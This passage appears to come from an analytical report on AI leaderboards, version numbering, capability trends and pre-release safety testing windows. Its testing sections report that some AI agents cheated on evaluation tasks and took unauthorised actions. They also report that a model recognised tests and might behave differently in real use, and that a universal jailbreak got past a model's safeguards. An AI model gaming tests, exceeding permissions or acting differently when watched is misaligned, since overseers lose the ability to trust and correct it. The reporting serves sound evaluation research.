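The ECI in the first half of 2026 resembles the second case. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the leads lasted 56, 28, 49 and 77 days, exactly the intervals between OpenAI's flagship releases. At the rate Segreto counted, seven labs made about 23 releases in those six months. The lead changed on three days, so p was about 0.13. Other labs released models often, but this did not affect how long an ECI lead lasted.

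### When the gap is smaller than the error

Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top, however small. Its table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 153.75, with an interval from 151.2 to 160.3. Gemini 3 Pro, released 23 days earlier, has 153.43, with an interval from 150.9 to 160.4. The gap is 0.32 points and each interval is more than 9 points wide. (GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.2, had a somewhat clearer lead of 1.3 points.)

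It is tempting to conclude that two models are tied whenever their intervals overlap, but overlap isn't a proper test. What matters is the uncertainty in the difference between the scores. If the scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂ (a measure of how far each estimate typically falls from the true value), and c is the covariance, which measures how far the errors move together, the standard error of the difference is

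√(s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

If two models' scores have independent standard errors, both equal to s, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 1.41s. A 90 per cent interval for the difference then excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.33s, but the two models' separate 90 per cent intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.29s. A gap of 3s would therefore be good evidence of a real lead even though the separate intervals overlap.

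Errors in the models' ECI scores are unlikely to be independent, because the models share many benchmarks and a single scale. In the same table, GPT-5 has an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, although Epoch AI sets its score at 150 by definition. Much of the intervals' width may therefore come from uncertainty about the whole scale, which would move GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro up or down together. Epoch AI's current method assigns no uncertainty to GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

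GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is still weak evidence that it is the more capable model. If the intervals are 90 per cent intervals and the errors are independent, the chance that GPT-5.2 is more capable is about 53 per cent. If the errors largely cancel and the standard error of the difference is 1 point, the chance is about 63 per cent. Epoch AI could calculate this chance directly by counting how often GPT-5.2 comes out ahead across the sets of plausible scores that its software generates.

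Small gaps like this matter because the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so it moves less than 2 points during a seven-week lead. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29. With another third of a point, Fable 5 would have led for 30 days, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have fallen from 77 days to 47. Epoch AI expects several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

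### Picking the best of 27

A lab can also improve its chances by testing many versions of a model in private and releasing the one with the best score. Each measured score is the version's true rating plus some luck. If a lab tests N equally good versions, the expected score of the best one is

true rating + m(N) × standard error

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. If each Arena rating has a standard error of 5 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will seem about 10 points better than it is. Carbon's lead over Argon in November was 7 points.

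Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many private versions of their models at once without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Using simulations and private versions of their own, the researchers showed that choosing the best of several versions systematically raises a provider's published rating.

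Part of the rise can be real, because the versions differ and the winner may well be the one people like most. But a version that pleases Arena's voters isn't necessarily better at anything else. The researchers tested this by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, which increased its win rate on a test built from Arena questions from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This favours companies whose models receive the most votes. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7 per cent.

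Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped collecting votes for 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that a model's strength relative to others stays the same, but visitors' questions change over time. If Arena stops collecting votes for a model early, the model's rating reflects older questions and opponents and may no longer be comparable with newer ratings.

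Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops its own models and has entered them on Arena. They disclose this and say the study began after they noticed how rarely one of their models appeared. Cohere would benefit from some of the changes they recommend, but the votes and the 27 versions can be checked without trusting Cohere's motives.

According to Willison, Arena replied that it designed its policy to stop companies from simply reporting their highest test score. It publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, which prevents the company from advertising the score of one version and selling another. Luck can still raise the published score, because the company can compare its private scores and release the version that did best.

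After release, new voters judge only the chosen version, so its rating should drift back towards its true level. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release. In July, it had started giving less weight to pairings that appear very often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

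These changes address only some of the criticism. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all private versions permanently and to limit how many each company could test at a time, for example to three. The "preliminary" label does neither. When leads last a few weeks, a model may also spend much of its time in first place before enough fresh votes have arrived to show whether it belonged there.

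## What a model generation means when versions arrive every few weeks

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. In AI, a generation can mean a new base model, a large increase in the computing used for training, a jump in measured capability, or just a new whole number in the product's name. GPT-4 was a new generation after GPT-3 in all four senses. The senses no longer coincided in 2025, when OpenAI released its largest model yet as GPT-4.5, then gave the number 5 to a model it had probably trained with much less computing.

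### A new base model

A lab can build many versions on one pretraining run, so engineers have good reason to count generations by base model. Sundar Pichai described Gemini 4 that way. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.7 each began a new generation by this test, even though their version numbers have decimals.

GPT-5 is harder to classify. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a family of models plus a router (software that picks a model for each request), and "more of a product release" than a new base. The post is by a self-described non-technical writer, and OpenAI has not disclosed which base it used. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI put a lot of post-training into a model smaller than GPT-4.5, but that model's base could have been new or old.

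GPT-6 Astra probably has a new base model, though the evidence is not conclusive. OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access, calls it the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's data-centre project.

Outsiders can therefore seldom apply this test. It is also too broad, because a lab that pretrains a tiny model has made a new base too, and nobody would call GPT-5 nano a generation of its own. To count as a new generation, the base has to be bigger or better than the last one, which leads to the other tests.

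### A hundred times the computing

OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole number as for the one before. If that rule defined the numbers, a model trained with C operations would be version

v = 4 + ½ log₁₀(C / C₄)

where C₄ is the figure for GPT-4. Every factor of 100 adds 1 to the version and every factor of 10 adds a half.

Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 used about three times as much. If each whole version number meant 100 times more compute, GPT-4.5 would be version 4.6, close to its real name, and GPT-5 would be version 4.2. Epoch AI labels the GPT-4.5 figure "likely" and the GPT-5 figure only "speculative", but the two would have to be wrong by a combined factor of almost six for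 GPT-5 to have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until about September 2024, most labs spent 100 times as much computing on pretraining as on post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which suddenly made extra post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that a lab could now cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

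OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But a large model takes longer on each attempt at a task, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and training material than it had. It also faced pressure from rivals, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the nickname for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as "a big disaster". He is guessing at what people inside OpenAI thought. If he is right, the model was named 4.5 instead of 5 because its results disappointed, and the match between that number and its training compute is partly luck.

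Compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 16 points higher on the ECI. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, by another speculative estimate, but scored 3 points lower.

Deciding which computing to count is also hard. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. And if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, part of the large model's compute should arguably count toward the smaller one's total. If GPT-4.5 had done this for GPT-5, adding its whole training run would move GPT-5 from version 4.2 to 4.7.

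In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure for Astra, so the prediction has not been tested.

### Points gained per version

Capability is easier to check, because Epoch AI publishes its scores. The table uses ECI estimates from June 2026.

| OpenAI | ECI | Gain | Anthropic | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
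| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | Opus 4 | 143.1 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.8 | −0.2 | Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | +3.9 | Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 155.9 | +2.1 | Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | +0.4 | Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | +2.4 | Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | +2.0 |

OpenAI gained 8.6 points in 259 days and Anthropic gained 15.2 points in 371 days. Nine of the ten steps raised the version number by 0.1, with gains ranging from slightly below zero to 5.9 points. The other step, from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, raised it by 0.4 and gained about as much as the 0.1 step that followed.

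Longer waits between versions didn't reliably bring bigger gains. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and scored no higher, while GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1 and brought the largest gain in its line. Across the ten steps from one version to the next, the correlation between days waited and points gained is about 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Measurement error explains some of this unevenness, but probably not most of it. When Epoch AI recalculated the index with data from 1 September 2026, the score of every model in the table changed by less than a point, and the same versions stood out as large and small steps. A version can also improve in ways the ECI doesn't measure, such as price or tone.

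Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By that rule, GPT-5.5 could handle tasks a little over three times as long as GPT-5 could, though the relationship may have changed since the launch.

### Whole-number steps

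Moving to a whole number did not bring an unusually large gain. In the September data, Opus 5 scored 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, less than the 5.0 points that separate Opus 4.6 from 4.5. Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line is even clearer, because its releases were almost evenly spaced:

| Step | Rise in number | Days | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 0.5 | 130 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.1 | 141 | 5.2 |
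| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 0.4 | 133 | 3.7 |

The smallest change of number brought the largest gain, and the new whole number brought the smallest.

The gains between whole-number versions are large. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, and Opus 5 scored 19 above Opus 4. GPT-6 Astra, at 166 by Lee's rounded figure, is 16 points above GPT-5. But these gains built up over 13 to 29 months, and customers had already received most of them in other models.

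How much of an improvement GPT-5 seemed therefore depended on which model people had used before. GPT-4o, which had powered ChatGPT since mid-2024, scored 128.8 in its first version, 21 points below GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.1 in April 2025, only 3 points below. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, reported that the experienced testers he followed considered the model only an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real difference in mathematical work. These testers had probably used o3 for months.

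GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was in line with earlier progress. Epoch AI found that time horizons increased 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They doubled about every six months in both periods, with 4.6 doublings in 29 months for GPT-5 and 5.2 in 33 months for GPT-4. Ordinary benchmarks are difficult to use for a direct comparison because, by the time GPT-5 came out, models had saturated most of the tests that GPT-3 could do at all.

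GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was about 4 points on the ECI, but the size of the gain varies widely on other measures. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra led Sol by 0.3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 61.2 to 60.9. After revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead. OpenAI's table also shows a large gain on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, from 22 to 65 per cent, and a small one on the coding test DeepSWE, from 72.7 to 74.1.

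Astra also cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol did at the time. A customer who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra moved to a larger tier as well as a newer version, and some of the improvement may come from the larger tier. The successor in the same tier was GPT-6 Sol, which was cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A name that the lab chooses

Under the remaining definition, a generation begins when the lab announces one, so GPT-5 started a new generation and GPT-4.5 did not. This is the only definition that can always be applied, and it requires no estimates.

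With GPT-5, OpenAI put a family of models and a router under one name, which was a real change for people who had been choosing between GPT-4o and o3. But a company can use a new name for a better base model, a new price list or a simpler menu of models, so customers can tell little from the name about which they are getting. If GPT-4.5 did begin as GPT-5, labs also choose the name after they have seen how good the model is, and a whole number would partly reflect a lab's confidence in its results.

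### Faster progress or smaller portions

A series of small steps could mean that AI is improving faster, or that labs are handing out the same progress more often. More frequent releases can even create an illusion of speed. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by g points a year and the lab releases it every T years. Just after a release the public has the latest model, and just before the next one it is gT points behind, so on average it is

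gT / 2

points behind. With g at 12, yearly releases leave the public 6 points behind on average, and monthly releases leave it half a point behind. A lab that switches from yearly to monthly releases lifts the average public score by 5.5 points, once, without any faster research.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed this problem. In one version of the analysis, the researchers drew a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, and read a score off the line for every day. In the example above, yearly and monthly releases then produce the same line. The researchers also ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on the main numbered releases of three labs, and on the best score available each day. Their main conclusions held in all four versions.

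The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each, the researchers compared eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, y = a + bt, which means constant progress. The fastest was a hyperbola,

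y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which shoots up to infinity at the date t₀. In between were a line with a possible bend, a quadratic, an exponential and others.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later scores. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far it missed the scores of the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated. On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

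The researchers offer two explanations for the exception. One is that labs have not trained for WeirdML's setting, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other is that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to see.

The first explanation matters more because it limits what the other results prove. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in law, writing or management may not have sped up as much. The three measures also overlap, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

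The cause is uncertain too. Labs began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within the same few months. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated the turning point from the data and found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by only 40 per cent, in October.

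Interpolation also doesn't correct for shorter release delays, which make progress look faster than it is. If labs cut the time between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two, the public record gains four months of progress that had already happened.

Even so, a doubling that appears in several measures and under four ways of preparing the data is unlikely to come from release dates alone. Epoch AI's September update puts the ECI frontier's growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones, with progress close to a straight line within each group. The straight line fitted to models released by June 2026 gave 165.3 points for 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out and scored 166. This was a modest test, because the 90 per cent prediction range ran from 162 to 171 and a fairly ordinary model would also have fallen within it. But the new generation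 stayed on the trend set by the point versions before it.

(METR's finding that Anthropic sped up after October 2025 doesn't contradict this, since it concerns one company and includes unreleased models.)

Capability is therefore growing faster but arriving in smaller steps. The size of a step is the yearly rate of gain multiplied by the time between releases. The ten steps from GPT-5 to 5.5 and from Opus 4 to 4.8 took 63 days on average. At 14 points a year, 63 days would bring a gain of 2.4 points, which was also the average gain per step. If OpenAI had kept the 29-month gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same rate would give about 34 points in one step.

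A step of 2.4 points is small compared with the uncertainty in a single score. GPT-5.5's 90 per cent interval in the September data, for example, runs from 156.4 to 161.5. The step is also close to the 2.6 points that GPT-4o gained over GPT-4 after 14 months. Customers now get an improvement of that size about every two months and may find each one hard to notice.

### When a whole number is still useful

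A whole version number is informative when the lab explains what changed. Google announced a much larger pretraining run for Gemini 4 before releasing it, so the 4 had a technical meaning. The new numbers in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 coincided with new top tiers, but buyers can see that from the tier names and price lists alone.

Within a tier, a model with a higher version number is usually better, but the number doesn't show how much better. In the September data, though, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.3 points below 3.5 Flash, effectively a tie, and Grok 4.3 Beta scored 2.9 points below the earlier Grok 4.20.

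Comparing version numbers across tiers can be badly misleading. GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick-answering model, scored 143.6, 15 points below GPT-5.5 and more than 6 below the original GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model released with it, is 8.9 points, slightly more than OpenAI gained from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Some of the largest improvements came without a new version number. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 5.5 points between its May and September 2024 snapshots, more than any single step between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 points above the first. By contrast, GPT-4o's May, August and November 2024 snapshots are within 0.6 points of one another. In all three cases, only the date distinguishes the models, so readers have to compare scores to tell whether the difference matters.

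A dated snapshot with measured scores is therefore the better description for comparing particular models, provided the scores come from the same calculation and settings. The ECI doesn't fully meet the condition on settings. Epoch AI calculates one score per model, so its table gives GPT-5.5 158.6 at both low and very high reasoning effort. A developer who runs GPT-5.5 at low effort to save money should expect weaker performance than that score suggests.

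## How much time is left for safety testing before release

Testers need to find a model's dangerous abilities before its release, while the lab can still add safeguards or hold the model back. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days for safety tests that had once taken months. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that the cuts had raised fears of a race towards powerful AI without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

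EA Crux Project's reference page *Lab Behavior & Industry* contrasts at least six months of testing for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3, a figure it takes from a newspaper's sources. Neither figure holds for every tester. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but that OpenAI did not state how long any of them had the model. METR spent at least 15 days on o3, though the newspaper's sources may well have been right about some other testers.

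### From checkpoint to final check

METR's dated log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the testing time was spent. OpenAI provided an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a version with visible reasoning the next day. METR sent a list of questions, such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November.

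METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected all the results in its report after the bug warning, except those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. That left two days before the preliminary version and a week before the release.

Setting up the tests takes up some of the testing time. Evaluators need a version of the model with fewer restrictions to measure what it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a checkpoint that refused fewer requests. Evaluators then have to connect the model to their own tasks and tools, and check whether failures come from the model or the connection.

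Running the tests is the easiest step to automate. METR had software agents attempt 170 tasks, using up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and more computers would have finished them sooner. People had to interpret the results. A monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed all 27 and confirmed 14, which cut the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

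Tests also need repeating, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. If a behaviour occurs in a share q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need about 3/q runs, where q is the probability that it occurs in a single run. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs to find. Computers can do short runs in parallel, but long ones are expensive. The UK institute gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, a job that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and the model succeeded once. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The institute also found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a test with a larger budget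 might have found a higher rate.

Some automated tests have to run in sequence. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it launched 20 AI agents at once to look for bad behaviour, pooled their findings and had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry. It repeated this about fifty times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. More computers could have run more agents in each round, but each round had to wait for the previous one to finish.

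The lab and the evaluator then discuss the results, and the lab repairs its safeguards. OpenAI describes this stage for GPT-6 Astra as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards), remediation and regression testing. Regression testing repeats known attacks after a fix, and a computer can do it overnight. Finding new attacks and deciding whether a fix is good enough still depend partly on skilled people.

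Safety tests should cover the version of a model that customers will get. SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released GPT-5.5, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. Repeating tests after release can correct a published result, but it is too late to inform the decision to release.

### Documented testing windows

Labs and evaluators have published enough dates to compare some testing windows. The table relies on their own reports where possible, but several rows use quotations that miclchen, a blogger, gathered from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, checking some of them by hand. The last two rows concern Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the length of METR's access to that model, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a *Financial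 Times* report that the UK institute had no access before release. Apollo Research, which also appears in the table, tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days from access to end of testing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days' access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
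| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week | miclchen |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days' work (OpenAI) or three weeks' (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks' work | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK institute | Access seven days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | 10 days from first checkpoint to preliminary report | METR |
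| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK institute | 8 days' testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days' testing for misalignment | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release, working time not stated | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days' access | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days' access | Anthropic |
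| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | UK institute | No access before release | Ticong |

The number of days testers have access to a model is a poor measure of how much testing they do. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which included the Easter weekend and only six weekdays. Three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand, and automated tests covered the rest. Apollo has indicated that it spent less time testing Opus 4.6 than the 12 days between its first checkpoint and the release would suggest.

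METR's testing time did not shrink steadily as releases sped up. It had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, before most of the speed-up. Its testing time grew to three weeks for GPT-5, then settled at around two. The UK institute's time with new Claude models fell more clearly, from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. The three days cover only misalignment tests, though, and the institute may have tested other risks separately.

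METR had Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, so a rushed launch does not obviously explain the missing test. Relations between the institute and Anthropic over cyber testing may have played a part. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic had then paused some external cyber evaluations. Neither has publicly given this as the reason. The Cabinet Office told the *Financial Times* that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

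Some other testing windows were also shorter than the release schedule required. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before the release. The UK institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, but the model's identifier is dated 1 November. If Anthropic had finalized the version by that date, it could have given the institute up to 12 more days without delaying the launch, though it may have needed that time to prepare safe access.

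The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic because they publish the most dates. For Google, miclchen found only that outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, and the collection has no entry for xAI. Testing periods that labs haven't disclosed could be longer or shorter than those in the table.

### Three weeks and twenty business days

Evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They have time to try basic prompts, known attacks and public benchmarks, but usually not to design a new test, adapt an old one, build special software around the model or repeat tests that went wrong. A short evaluation can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is less reliable for ruling one out, because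 the evaluator may have used the wrong test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's could have reached the EU figure of 20 business days. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, and there were 20 weekdays from then until the day before its release. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays, and it is unclear whether it kept its access until the launch. For Mythos 5.1, METR had half the EU figure. The figure is guidance for most cases, so a shorter window does not by itself show that a company broke the code.

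Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, or roughly half the average interval between flagships at OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.2 came out about four weeks after GPT-5.1, so evaluators would have needed access to it around the time GPT-5.1 was released to get the full twenty days. This is possible if the lab has finished the new model by then. Like a government review of fixed length, the testing period need not lengthen the interval between releases.

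The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so a finished model held back for 28 days would still fall about one point behind it, compared with an average gain of 2.4 points per version. If the lab instead keeps improving the model during the test, evaluators test a version that customers never receive. METR ran into this problem within ten days, when OpenAI replaced the first checkpoint it had supplied. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that longer testing windows take more of the lab's staff time.

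Longer windows also strain the evaluators. If each test takes W days and a new model arrives every T days, the average number of models under test at once is

W / T

If four labs each release a flagship every 58 days, one arrives every 14.5 days on average. An evaluator who tests them all, with a 28-day window for each, would be testing about two models at a time. Segreto counted one release every eight days in early 2026. At that rate, the evaluator would be testing an average of 3.5 models at a time with 28-day windows, or 0.9 with one-week windows. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window brings more expert hours. But an organisation with few specialists could get a longer window for every model and still spend no more hours on each one.

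### Assessments left incomplete

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. Anthropic had given it checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo and Anthropic agreed that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

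The UK institute did report results on the same model after three working days. It had tasks on which it could compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and it looked mainly for attempts to sabotage AI safety research but found none. It had the same difficulty as Apollo, though it was less visible. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for Opus 4.5.

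Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, at least in the institute's scenarios. The institute warned that the model might act differently in real use, or sabotage research so rarely that the tests missed it. Three days were enough to run a set of tests and compare three models, but not to settle whether such tests still work on a model that can recognise them. Even 20 business days might have been too few.

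The UK institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but the version it then gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

OpenAI reported that its other outside testers had also found serious jailbreaks, and that the final version blocked all the ones they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That fairly describes the evidence about the final version, although the article accepts that the new safeguards may be robust. Blocking known attacks doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand another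 six hours of expert work. The fault was a technical mistake, but OpenAI released the model without resolving that question, which testers could have answered before launch with a corrected version and a few more days.

METR also failed to get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, but concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### Smaller steps between versions

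A version that changes little from its predecessor should need less new testing, and METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had studied GPT-5 for three weeks and found that further incremental development was unlikely to let AI take over AI research or survive on its own outside human control. Its study of the newer model could therefore be shorter and mainly check that the step was incremental. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This fitted the earlier trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement.

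METR extended the trend by six months and estimated that, in a bad case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It considered this too low to pose the dangers it was studying, provided no breakthrough broke the trend. That conclusion applied only until April 2026, after which someone had to do the longer analysis again. Six steps of 2.4 ECI points add up to about a year's progress, so a lab that compares each version only with the last one can make large gains overall without any single step looking large.

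A small overall improvement can also hide a large change in one dangerous skill. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the version number rose by 0.1 and the ECI score by 2.4 points, exactly the average. But the success rate on Irregular's long hacking scenarios rose from 9 to 26 per cent, and GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, which GPT-5.4 had not managed. Testers could not have known this from the size of the overall improvement, so a lab has to run at least some tests in each dangerous field before it can decide that a version needs only a short assessment.

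### Faster tests and slower evidence

OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times* was partly right. Automated tests can cover more cases in a day than a team of people could in months, and a lab can repeat them on every checkpoint. Evaluators can also reuse the tests, which probably explains why the UK institute could compare three Claude models so quickly. The number of days spent testing is therefore a worse measure of thoroughness than it was for GPT-4.

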